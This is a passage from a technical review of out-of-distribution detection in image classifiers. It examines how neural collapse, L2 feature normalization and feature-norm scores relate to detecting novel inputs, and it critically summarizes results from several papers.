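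To test how well the features can separate familiar from novel inputs, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar inputs and of one particular novel dataset, which no real detector would have. They treat the shortfall of this "oracle" from a perfect AUROC as irreducible error, meaning error that no feature-based detector could avoid. On a set of novel images chosen to be close to ImageNet, this error was over 5% even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The result can also be read more hopefully, since an error of this size means the features keep most of the difference between familiar and novel images.

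Existing scores perform much worse than the oracle, largely because they give weight to directions that don't matter for the novel data. When Li and colleagues chose the best directions with knowledge of the novel data, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that were best for one novel dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

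Another problem with logits is that uncertainty about the label is not the same as novelty. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could reasonably have more than one label. Networks are uncertain about these familiar images, and logit scores distinguished them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, produced the same range of confidence as ordinary ImageNet images.

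Li and colleagues consider several possible fixes. One is to combine features with logits, but this helped only for some networks and datasets, and it can't help where the features overlap. Another is to average over many plausible networks and use their disagreement as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement shrinks as training data accumulates, even though novel inputs remain just as novel. A third is to add an explicit class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as novel but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

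They concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. This agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's result for 80 additional classes, and it weakens the claim that nothing in training leads classifiers to learn the necessary distinctions. Training a network to separate cats from foxes and wolves makes it more likely to learn features that also separate cats from dogs.

A further reply follows from their own treatment of generative models, which estimate the density $p(x)$ of familiar inputs. By Bayes' rule, whether $x$ is novel depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{novel})/p(x)$, and the numerator is unknown before deployment. They illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, whose mean is far too low,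 gives 92.1%, because its density falls steadily as $x$ increases across the data and so ranks the inputs in the best possible order. If the novel data had mean $-2$, the same model would give an AUROC of 7.9%.

Therefore, no detector can determine from familiar data alone whether an input is novel, and every method depends on some guess about what novel inputs will be like. Some imperfect scores can still be better than others. The argument also applies to any classifier trained only on known classes, whatever its NC1 value, so it gives no reason to prefer a less collapsed network to a more collapsed one.

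## Whether detection tracks collapse across many trained networks

The theory does not determine where novel inputs land, so researchers have to measure it. The easiest way is to take networks trained for other purposes, measure how collapsed each one is, and compare how well they detect novel inputs. This can cover many networks, but networks that differ in collapse usually differ in other ways too.

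### Which scores suit which networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detection scores, half based on logits or probabilities and half on features. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers (ViTs). The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, and Tiny ImageNet. The training methods were ordinary cross-entropy and two others that let the network indicate uncertainty during training, for example by assigning probability to an option to abstain.

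The novel datasets are graded near, mid or far by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The grade depends on the training set, so images of house numbers are mid for the CIFAR networks and far for the Tiny ImageNet networks.

One of their two main metrics is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. Suppose a detector accepts inputs one at a time, starting with the most familiar. AUGRC is the share of all inputs that it has wrongly accepted so far, averaged over the whole sequence, so lower is better. They test novel inputs only against correctly classified familiar ones, so every wrongly accepted input is novel. If a share $\pi$ of the inputs is novel, then

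$$\text{AUGRC} = \pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{\pi^2}{2}.$$

This is the probability that the first of two random inputs is novel and scores higher than the second. The first term covers pairs in which the second input is familiar, and the second term covers pairs in which both are novel. For a fixed mix of inputs, AUGRC therefore ranks detectors exactly as AUROC does.

They used eight measures of collapse, all computed on training data. These include the NC1 value, the evenness of the lengths and angles of the class means and of the weight vectors, and the gap between weights and means, which should shrink to zero under NC3. That gap averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 on the VGG-13 networks, depending on the training set, and between 0.85 and 1.27 on the ViTs. By this measure, only the VGG-13 networks were close to collapse.

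Different scores did best on the two kinds of network. On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit did best for near novel inputs. For mid and far inputs, the best scores included the cosine between the features and the class means, and a score that estimates the distance to the decision boundary. On the ViTs, the leading groups for near, mid and far inputs all included scores that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

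A plausible reason is that a familiar input in a tightly collapsed network has a cosine of nearly 1 with its class mean, so even a small deviation stands out. In a loosely clustered network, the mean describes its class less well. But the ViTs also differ from the VGG-13 networks in architecture and pretraining, and either could explain why other scores performed better.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used a Mantel test to examine the link between collapse and detection within each kind of network. The test correlates the differences in collapse measures between pairs of networks with the differences in their rankings of the detection scores. The correlation was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three VGG-13 training methods and 0.70 for the ViTs. After they controlled for performance on familiar inputs, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.59. In all four groups, the strongest single measure was one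 of the angles between weight vectors, not the NC1 value.

A Mantel test compares differences between networks, so these correlations show that similar scores work well on networks with similar geometry. They do not show whether collapse helps detection, because the result would be the same if the more collapsed networks were better at detection, worse, or equally good with different scores. The correlations do suggest one reason studies disagree, since a study that tests only one family of scores may be using the one that suits its networks.

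They then tried to choose detectors from the collapse measures alone. They fitted a predictor for each score on the VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks it had not seen. The predictor shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for each network. They measured regret, the difference in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22:

| Choice of scores | Near | Mid | Far |
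|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score for all networks | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist predicted from collapse | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Shortlisting detection scores by collapse measures reduced regret by 55% to 80% relative to the best single score. More than half of that reduction also appeared with a random shortlist, because the best of eight scores usually beats any one score. Relative to a random shortlist, which is the fairer comparison, the reduction was 36% for near and mid inputs and 65% for far ones. This advantage disappeared on fine-tuned ViTs and on a set of 47 ImageNet models, where random shortlists did about as well. The collapse measures therefore provide useful information about detectors, but so far only among closely related convolutional networks.

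Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also projected the features onto the main directions in which the training features vary. On the convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, which fits the earlier calculation in which directions with tiny training variance distorted this score. The improved score was still not in the leading group on any of these networks.

### Wider networks

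A network's size affects both how far it collapses and how well it detects novel inputs. Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained four architectures at fixed depth and widths from 1 to 128. A standard ResNet-18 has a width of 64 on this scale. They trained the convolutional networks for 4,000 epochs and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

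The researchers were looking for double descent, in which test error falls as a network grows, rises near the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. They randomly changed 20% of the training labels to make this pattern visible. With detection scores that use the logits, AUROC dipped near that same network size and then recovered to varying degrees. Some scores that use only the features showed no dip.

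They also derived the dip for a simple linear classifier with $p$ input variables and $n$ training examples. The bound on its error, which covers both familiar and novel inputs, contains a noise term multiplied by

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\; (p \le n-2) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\; (p \ge n+2).$$

With 1,000 examples, the factor is about 1 for 500 variables, 110 for 990, and about 1 again for 2,000. Near the critical size, the classifier can fit the noisy labels only with extreme weights, which make its confidence unreliable on any new input. This derivation does not involve neural collapse.

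They examined collapse to ask why some architectures detect better when wide and others when narrow. For each architecture, they compared the best network below the critical size with the widest one. The last three columns give the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, first for the narrow network and then for the wide one. The NECO score, from the 2023 paper of that name, measures how much of a feature vector's length lies in the subspace that the training features occupy.

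| Network | NC1 value, narrow ÷ wide | Accuracy, wide ÷ narrow | Max. softmax probability | Energy | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-block CNN | 0.88 | 0.99 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 70.8 → 70.2 | 72.4 → 70.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 71.2 → 75.4 | 67.6 → 73.6 | 69.9 → 75.3 |
| Swin transformer | 1.70 | 1.07 | 61.9 → 65.4 | 55.5 → 66.9 | 62.6 → 68.1 |
| ViT | 2.32 | 0.89 | 65.2 → 63.0 | 63.1 → 66.8 | 66.3 → 67.4 |

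A ratio above 1 in the second column means that the wide network is more collapsed. Ben Ammar and colleagues conclude that this ratio tracks detection better than the accuracy ratio does. For energy and NECO, the NC1 ratio predicts the direction of change in all four architectures, and accuracy predicts it in three. For the softmax score, accuracy predicts it in all four and the NC1 ratio in three. The two ratios disagree only on the ViT. Widening it made it more collapsed but less accurate, which improved detection with energy and NECO and worsened it with the softmax score.

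The ViT is therefore the most informative row, because its collapse and accuracy moved in opposite directions, but it is only one architecture. The size of the change also does not follow collapse closely. The ViT has the largest NC1 ratio, but its energy score improved by only 3.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the Swin transformer. The corrupted labels also make these networks unusual, because a network that fits those labels completely has to pull a mislabelled photograph of a cat towards the mean of the wrong class.

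Small networks were sometimes competitive. Against the SUN collection of scenes, the narrow CNN reached an AUROC of 76.1% with the softmax score, about the same as the wide ResNet-18's best result of 75.8%.

### A peak before the end of training

In an earlier study, *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) compared stages of training instead of sizes. They tracked detection with the energy score while training on CIFAR-10. FPR95 was good around epoch 60 and then got worse, even though test accuracy was still improving. They also found an intermediate stage that was better than the final one with several architectures and learning-rate schedules, and when training on CIFAR-100.

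The network still misclassified some training images at epoch 60, so the peak came before the terminal phase in which Papyan, Han and Donoho described collapse. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to these misclassified images. They were atypical examples of their classes, and as the network learned them, it also became more confident about novel inputs. The test loss was still falling, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense.

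Their remedy makes a finished network forget the atypical examples. They temporarily delete a small random share of its weights, which tends to make it misclassify the atypical images first, and record the resulting average training loss $\hat\ell$. They then restore the weights and fine-tune the network to minimize

$$|\ell - \hat\ell\,| + \hat\ell ,$$

where $\ell$ is its current loss. Because $\hat\ell$ is constant, fine-tuning raises the loss whenever it is below $\hat\ell$ and lowers it whenever it is above. The results for CIFAR-10, averaged over several novel datasets, were:

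| Network | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, fully trained | 94.0% | 42.7% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet-101, after forgetting | 92.8% | 33.3% | 93.7% |
| Wide ResNet, fully trained | 93.9% | 58.5% | 87.7% |
| Wide ResNet, after forgetting | 92.7% | 40.4% | 91.7% |

Detection improves substantially, with a loss of about one point of accuracy, but not for novel inputs that resemble the training data. With the DenseNet, FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 41.6% on textures but stayed at 54.6% on CIFAR-100, where AUROC dropped from 89.0% to 88.3%. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the method reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 64.6% and left AUROC unchanged. A variant avoids the loss of accuracy by learning a mask for detection and leaving the original classifier intact.

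Memorization and collapse are hard to separate here, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure collapse. To collapse a class completely, a network has to map the most unusual examples to the same point as the most typical ones. Raising the training loss may reverse both memorization and collapse, so its success does not show which one harmed detection.

These results explain an apparent conflict with older findings that more accurate classifiers detect novel inputs better. Those findings compare different networks, and the table shows the same pattern, with the DenseNet ahead of the wide ResNet on both accuracy and detection. Within each network, however, the less accurate version detects better. A study that pooled different architectures could miss this relationship within each network.

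*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) extends the comparison to whole training recipes, using 56 ImageNet checkpoints. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, all of them are ResNet-50 networks, and no detector was best for every recipe. Average AUROC rose with accuracy from adversarially trained networks up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that achieve higher accuracy through strong regularization, such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. The pattern of detection peaking before accuracy therefore also appears among finished networks, though the cause may be different.

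### Similar accuracy, different collapse

Researchers might try to isolate the effect of collapse by comparing networks that classify equally well but have collapsed to different degrees. Zhao and colleagues trained such networks in the clothing experiment described earlier, using six optimizers, and all six runs ended with almost no training errors. The final NC1 value was 0.04 with Adam, a fifth of the value with AdamW. It was 0.13 with Signum, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. Applying weight decay separately, as AdamW does, raised the value to 0.26 for SGD and 0.30 for Signum. The gap between weights and class means ranged from 0.29 to 1.40.

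Networks with the same training loss can still differ in their level of collapse. Two of the SGD runs differed only in momentum, which controls how much past gradients carry over into the current step. These runs reached nearly identical losses but clearly different levels of collapse.

The choice of optimizer complicates comparisons between studies. Two studies can use the same architecture and dataset and report nearly the same accuracy, yet their networks' NC1 values can differ severalfold because one used Adam and the other AdamW. If their detection results disagree, collapse is a possible reason, but so is anything else the optimizer changes. Zhao and colleagues also warn that collapse measures often level off at small positive values, which can be mistaken for convergence to full collapse. A paper that describes its networks as "collapsed" therefore needs to report the measures themselves.

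### What changes together with collapse

Correlations between collapse and detection are hard to interpret because most choices that affect collapse can also affect detection in other ways. Longer training tightens the class clusters, but it also raises accuracy and makes the network more confident. Depth is another such choice. When Ben Ammar and colleagues varied depth at a fixed width, they again found double descent in both accuracy and detection.

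Regularization is especially hard to use as a test of how collapse affects detection. Zhao and colleagues found that weight decay was necessary for collapse in training runs of practical length, but Zhu and colleagues found that increasing it had opposite effects on detection in two architectures. Compared with their baseline, a weight decay of 0.01 worsened FPR95 from 38.3% to 47.6% on the DenseNet and improved it from 58.5% to 50.2% on the wide ResNet. It lowered accuracy on both. Without collapse measures for these runs, either result could be due to collapse, to the loss of accuracy, or to some other effect of smaller weights.

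Statistical controls help only partly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier controlled for performance on familiar inputs, but detection across ResNet-50 recipes improves and then worsens as accuracy increases, so a linear correction cannot fully remove the effect of accuracy. Their comparison of matched networks also showed that the association between collapse and detector rankings followed the training method. The collapse measures may therefore partly indicate how a network was trained, which would be enough to predict which detector suits it even if collapse itself had no effect. They state that their associations may not be causal.

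The choice of score adds a separate problem, because it can reverse the sign of a correlation. The three-class example shows how. Take weights $w_c = 5\mu_c$ again and compare two inputs:

| Input | Features | Max. logit | Max. softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, between classes 1 and 2 | (0.45, 0.78, 0) | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| Novel, short but pointing towards class 1 | (0.3, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 0.83 |

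The maximum logit correctly ranks the familiar input as more familiar, but the softmax probability reverses the order. If a change in training shortens the features of novel inputs but leaves more familiar test images between classes, detection by the maximum logit can improve while detection by the softmax probability gets worse. This may have happened in the wide ViT, which was less accurate and did better with energy but worse with the softmax score. A study that used only one of these scores would have reported a clear effect of collapse, but the direction of that effect would have depended on which score it used.

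Correlations within a single network aren't affected by differences in architecture, but the other problems remain. Haas and colleagues compare collapse with detection across epochs, but accuracy also changes during training. Harun and colleagues compare them across layers, which also differ in depth. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose a more direct test, training networks with controlled degrees of collapse and checking whether the best detectors change as predicted. The two SGD runs with equal loss suggest that researchers could do this while holding the training loss nearly constant.

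## Experiments that make networks collapse sooner

Changing the training of one kind of network so that it collapses sooner is a more direct test than comparing finished networks. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this by adding one line of code that rescales every feature vector to length 1. Their networks collapsed up to five times faster and mostly became better at detecting novel inputs, which suggests that collapse helps.

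Haas and colleagues (2023) used the same line of code but argued that collapse discards useful information and that the rescaling preserves it. The two explanations concern different parts of the feature vector, and most of the apparent contradiction disappears when its direction and length are considered separately.

### L2 normalization and the density score

L2 normalization divides the features by their length before they reach the last layer:

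$$\hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\max(\|h(x)\|,\ \varepsilon)} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last layer then receives only the direction of the feature vector. The network can no longer reduce its loss by making features longer, so it has to separate the classes by angle.

Haas and colleagues expected normalization to speed up collapse because it puts the features on a sphere, where the vertices of a simplex also lie. They write that it enforces the equal-length half of NC2 from the start, but it fixes only the length of each feature vector. The class means can still differ in length if some classes are more spread out than others. Normalization also limits the length of the features, which is one of the conditions under which Graf, Hofer and colleagues proved that collapse minimizes the cross-entropy.

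The detection score in the 2022 paper is the Gaussian density score of Mukhoti and colleagues, applied to the normalized features:

$$s(x) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c\; \mathcal N\big(\hat h(x);\ \mu_c, \Sigma_c\big) .$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$, and $\mathcal N$ is a Gaussian density whose mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ come from that class's normalized training features. An input scores high if its features lie inside a class cluster.

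Feature collapse would make this score unreliable. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that feature collapse can't be present if the densities of familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. Overlap does not prove feature collapse, though, because two different points can have the same density. To prevent feature collapse, they use spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between its inputs, and an activation function that keeps a fraction of each negative value.

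Haas and colleagues argued that these measures don't determine how the classes are arranged. A classifier can reach high accuracy with loose, irregularly placed clusters, as long as its last layer can separate them. Tighter clusters that are further apart would leave more empty space, where Haas and colleagues expected unfamiliar inputs to fall. But they doubted that the widest possible spacing was ideal, because similar classes should be able to stay closer together.

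The experiments used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 15 random starts for each setting. The baseline networks trained for 350 epochs without L2 normalization. The normalized networks trained for only 60 epochs (ResNet-18) or 100 (ResNet-50), with the learning-rate reductions moved earlier to fit. The novel images came from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a dataset of house numbers.

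### Earlier collapse and better detection

Normalization sped up collapse. In ResNet-18 networks without the other architectural changes, NC1 after 60 epochs was 1.97 without normalization and 0.15 with it. Most of the other collapse measures also fell by about a factor of ten. By nearly every measure, 60 epochs with normalization produced slightly more collapse than 350 epochs without it.

Detection also improved. With images of house numbers as the novel inputs, the normalized ResNet-18 reached a mean AUROC of 93.8% after 60 epochs, compared with 91.5% for the baseline after 350. The lowest AUROC among the 15 networks rose more, from 87.7% to 92.4%, which matters because an engineer who trains a single network may get an unlucky random start. Classification accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

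For ResNet-50, mean AUROC was slightly lower with normalization (94.5% against 95.5%), but worst-case AUROC improved by 2.4 points and accuracy was higher than the baseline's. The normalized networks again needed less than a third of the training time.

Haas and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks for 60 epochs with different combinations of normalization and the other architectural changes. Every combination with L2 normalization had a higher mean AUROC, and a higher worst case, than every combination without it. This is good evidence that normalization helps, but weaker evidence that collapse is the reason. Unnormalized networks are also less accurate after 60 epochs, so normalization may speed up learning in general. The comparison with the 350-epoch baseline avoids that problem, but the two groups in it had collapsed to similar degrees, so a small difference in collapse would have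 to explain the whole difference in detection.

Haas and colleagues also fitted the density score's Gaussians to the logits instead of the features, and detection was worse in every case. They then measured how much the features varied along each of the 512 main directions of the training features. The first 10 directions contained nearly all of the training features' variation. In the other 502, the features of house-number images varied more than those of CIFAR-10 test images. The ten logits discard most of the variation in these 502 directions. At least some novel images therefore resemble input A in the three-class example, which lay mostly outside the class subspace.

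### Training on the collapse measures themselves

Haas and colleagues recorded the 15 unnormalized ResNet-18 networks every ten epochs during training and compared AUROC with NC2, the collapse measure for the angles between class means. The correlation was $-0.894$, so detection tended to be better when the class means were more evenly spaced.

Most of this correlation came from early training, when accuracy, spacing and detection all improved together. It disappeared between epochs 150 and 350, when the networks continued to collapse but the more collapsed ones were no better at detection.

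Their next experiment trained networks directly on the collapse measures. They took the 15 unnormalized networks after epoch 50, when accuracy and AUROC had roughly levelled off, and trained two copies of each for another 20 epochs. One copy continued with cross-entropy, as a control. For the other, they replaced cross-entropy with the collapse measures that have usable gradients, which excludes NC4 because it counts misclassified examples. Both copies used the same reduced learning rate.

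After two epochs, AUROC had risen by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the networks trained on the collapse measures and 0.8 points in the controls. The controls' average gain never exceeded 1.7 points over the full 20 epochs. (A figure caption misprints the larger gain as 0.38, or 38 points, instead of 0.038.) Training accuracy and cross-entropy changed little in the networks trained on collapse, so better classification does not explain their gain. This is the best evidence in either paper that collapse can improve detection.

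After about five epochs, nearly all of these networks performed worse than at their peak. The level of collapse did not predict a network's AUROC, whether using any single measure or all of them together.

In the final version of the paper, Haas and colleagues investigated the decline by counting false positives. They combined the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the novel images and counted how many novel images were among the 10,000 highest scores. They also continued training other networks on cross-entropy for comparison:

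| Network | Continued training | Average increase in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalized, trained on collapse measures | 20 epochs | Over 500 |
| Normalized, trained on cross-entropy | Epochs 60 to 150 | 54 |
| Unnormalized, trained on cross-entropy | Epochs 350 to 500 | At most 20 |

They conclude that too much collapse pulls novel images into the class clusters, because false positives increased as the clusters tightened. This is plausible, but the number of false positives depends only on how the images rank relative to each other. It would also increase if familiar test images clustered less tightly than the training images and ended up outside the clusters.

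Suppose familiar test images typically lie at a distance of 1 from their class mean and novel images at a distance of 3, a ratio of 3. If training halves only the familiar distance, the ratio doubles to 6. If it halves both distances, the ratio stays at 3. If it halves only the novel distance, because the training images have collapsed but the familiar test images have not, the ratio falls to 1.5. The class clusters in the training data could look the same in all three cases.

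Haas and colleagues note that in the false-positive experiments, training on the collapse measures made detection worse, even though the measures ended up similar to those from cross-entropy training. Two networks can therefore look about equally collapsed on their training data but differ in how well they detect novel inputs. Haas and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy also helps keep distances in feature space proportional to differences between inputs, but they did not test this separately.

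The second preprint concluded that collapse "mediates" detection performance, but the final version concludes only that the two are linked when the density score is the detector. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because some additional collapse improved detection in partly trained networks but further collapse made it worse.

### Why normalization lengthens familiar features

The density score in the 2022 paper normalizes the feature vectors of both training and test images, so it uses only their direction and discards their length. In their 2023 paper, Haas and colleagues again normalized the features during training, but at test time they used the length before normalization, $\|h(x)\|$, as the detection score. Longer feature vectors indicate more familiar inputs.

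Their explanation starts from the gradient. With normalization, the loss $L$ depends only on the direction of $h$, so multiplying $h$ by a positive number $t$ changes nothing:

$$L(t\,h) = L(h) \quad \text{for all } t>0 .$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t=1$ gives

$$h \cdot \nabla_h L = 0 .$$

The gradient is therefore at right angles to the feature vector. The chain rule gives the same result in a more explicit form:

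$$\nabla_h L = \frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(I - \hat h \hat h^\top\right)\nabla_{\hat h} L ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix in parentheses removes the part of the gradient that points along $h$.

Now suppose gradient descent moves the feature vector by $-\eta\,\nabla_h L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. By Pythagoras, the new squared length is

$$\|h - \eta\,\nabla_h L\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \eta^2\,\|\nabla_h L\|^2 .$$

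Every step that turns the vector also lengthens it. For example, a vector of length 5 grows to a length of $\sqrt{25+100}$, or 11.2, after 100 steps of length 1, each at right angles to its current direction. In training, the steps tend to get smaller as the vector grows, because of the factor $1/\|h\|$. The added length does not affect the loss, since normalization removes it before the last layer.

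Face recognition researchers had already noticed this growth and considered it a nuisance. Haas and colleagues treat it as a record of how much training has moved an image's features. They combine it with the theory of coherent gradients, which holds that weight updates mainly strengthen the patterns that many training images share. Images containing these patterns should end up with long feature vectors. Novel images usually contain fewer of these patterns, so their feature vectors should be shorter. This explanation resembles Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, but uses the length of the feature vector instead of the maximum logit.

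Ordinary training tends to reduce such differences in length. Under exact collapse, all training features have the same length if the global mean is at the origin. Haas and colleagues suggest that a network achieves this by learning to produce features of similar length for any input, including novel ones. They compared CIFAR-10 test images, images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 images with scrambled pixels, and random noise. In an unnormalized ResNet-18 trained for 350 epochs, all four had nearly the same average feature length. In a normalized ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs, the unscrambled CIFAR-10 images had much longer and more varied features than the other three.

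The derivation is exact only if gradient descent moves the feature vectors directly, as in the unconstrained features model. In a real network, gradient descent changes the weights, and an update computed from one image also moves the features of others. Those movements need not be at right angles to the feature vectors, so some features can become shorter. Weight decay can also shorten features.

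Feature norms do not always grow in practice. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) concurrently proposed essentially the same method. According to its supplement, the average feature norms of both familiar and novel images fell substantially as a ResNet-18 trained with normalization, but rose in an ordinary network. This does not undermine the score, because detection requires only a difference between the two groups, but it shows that growth through right-angled steps is not the whole explanation.

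Haas and colleagues tested their account by grouping CIFAR-10 training images by their final feature norm and summing how much their features changed from epoch to epoch. In the normalized network, the images with the longest features changed most. In the unnormalized network, all groups had changed by about the same amount after 350 epochs. The result matches the prediction, but the test is weaker than it looks. Haas and colleagues measured change in the features before normalization, and a vector that grows to length 40 has to change more than one that stays below 10, whatever made it grow. Measuring how far each vector turned would be more informative.

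### How well the feature norm detects novel inputs

The next table shows the AUROC of the feature norm for networks trained on CIFAR-10, first without normalization and then with it. As before, the unnormalized ResNets trained for 350 epochs, the normalized ResNet-18 for 60, and the normalized ResNet-50 for 100.

| Network | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.8 → 97.4 | 81.0 → 88.7 | 93.7 → 92.6 |
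| ResNet-50 | 85.8 → 98.6 | 77.7 → 90.4 | 93.8 → 94.1 |
| VGG-16 | 82.4 → 95.8 | 84.4 → 88.4 | 92.4 → 92.0 |
| Compact transformer | 62.2 → 92.0 | 70.9 → 89.7 | 96.4 → 96.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 82.1 → 88.4 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 88.2 → 89.2 |

The feature norm became a better score for detecting both near and far novel images in all five architectures. For ResNet-18, FPR95 fell from 76.6% to 14.8% on house numbers, but only from 66.5% to 55.4% on CIFAR-100, so the detector still accepted more than half of the near novel images.

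These gains overstate the benefit of normalization, because the feature norm is a poor score for an unnormalized network. A fairer baseline for house numbers is the density score in the 2022 paper, which reached 91.5% on unnormalized ResNet-18 networks trained for 350 epochs. A normalized network with the feature norm gains 5.9 points over that baseline, not 19.6. For ResNet-50, the gain over the density score is 3.1 points.

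In the two papers, ResNet-18 networks trained for 60 epochs reached 93.8% on house numbers with the density score, which uses only the direction of the normalized features, and 97.4% with the feature norm, which is their length. The numbers come from separate experiments, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the length contains information that the direction lacks.

Scores based on the logits do about as well as the norm if normalization is switched off at test time, so that the length of the features can affect them. The maximum logit reached 96.9% on house numbers. The softmax probability reached 96.8%, but only after Haas and colleagues scaled the features down, because long features otherwise push nearly all the probabilities close to 1. They chose the scaling factor using test data, so they recommend the norm, which needs no scaling.

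The feature norm also varies among images of known classes. When Haas and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 test images into 125 groups by feature norm, accuracy rose almost steadily with the norm in the normalized network, but the trend was much noisier in the unnormalized one. This supports the idea that the norm reflects how familiar an image is, but it also means that a detector based on the norm will tend to flag unusual images of known classes along with novel inputs.

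The method's success depends on the training data. For a ResNet-18 trained on German traffic signs, the norm was no better than chance without normalization. With normalization, the network improved from 50.5% to 95.6% on house numbers and from 45.7% to 93.6% on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 improved less, from 83.0% to 91.1% on house numbers and from 73.2% to 77.1% on CIFAR-10.

Normalization made networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, slightly worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images. AUROC fell from 63.5% to 62.0% for ResNet-18 and from 66.2% to 64.8% for ResNet-50, although both improved by more than 17 points on house numbers. Normalization also reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 46.5% to 39.9%. Haas and colleagues speculate that when a task has many classes or is hard for the network, collapse may be incomplete and feature norms may keep more of their information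 without normalization, which would leave less room for normalization to improve detection.

Longer training brought no consistent benefit either. Training the normalized ResNet-50 for 350 epochs instead of 100 lowered its AUROC from 98.6% to 96.1% on house numbers and from 90.4% to 88.9% on CIFAR-100, while accuracy rose by half a point. ResNet-18 got worse on house numbers but slightly better on CIFAR-100. Haas and colleagues also found that detection with the density score fell by a few percentage points after 350 epochs. Stopping training at the highest validation accuracy may therefore miss the best point for detection.

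### Direction and length

The 2022 paper gives the impression that normalization helps because it causes collapse, while the 2023 paper gives the impression that it helps by protecting the features from collapse. Later papers repeat both readings. *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites Haas and colleagues for the finding that normalization induces early collapse and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites them for the finding that features close to collapse make novel inputs harder to separate, and that normalization partly mitigates this.

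A version of the three-class example shows how both can be right. Suppose each class has two training examples, with features of length 4 and 20 that point exactly along the class mean. After normalization the two features coincide and NC1 is 0, because the network has collapsed completely in direction. Before normalization they are far apart and NC1 is 0.30, higher than the 0.24 of the loose set in the original example, because the lengths have not collapsed at all.

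Two novel inputs show what each part can detect:

| Novel input | Direction after normalization | Length | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0), same as class 1 | 2, shorter than any training example | Length only |
| (6, 0, 8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8), far from every class | 10, within the range of the training examples | Direction only |

The 2022 paper's density score would miss the first input, and the feature norm would miss the second. A detector that combines the feature norm with a measure of direction could detect both.

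This accounts for the different conclusions, but the two explanations are not equally well supported. The 2022 paper shows that tighter directions can help a density score, up to a point. The 2023 paper shows that length can be informative when the loss does not force all lengths to be equal. Haas and colleagues state there that their method does not need collapse to work. They also describe the connection to collapse in their earlier paper as unclear.

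Normalization could also have improved the density score for a reason unrelated to collapse. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein normalized the features of trained ImageNet networks only when computing the Mahalanobis score. This improved detection, which they attribute to the original feature norms varying too much to fit the Gaussian distributions that the score assumes. The density score makes a similar assumption, so some of the improvement in the 2022 paper may come from features that fit a Gaussian better. Normalizing the baseline networks' features after training would show how much of the improvement has this cause.

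Other work also links feature norms to familiarity, but does not always explain the link in the same way. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) found that the norm's ability to detect novel inputs correlates strongly with how varied the on-off patterns of a network's neurons are. This property does not depend on class labels. They also point out that the norm records which neurons are active but misses the information in those that stay off, so it can flag familiar inputs by mistake. Haas and colleagues caution that this analysis relied on very long training (800 epochs for a ResNet-18) and on extra layers on top of the usual features.

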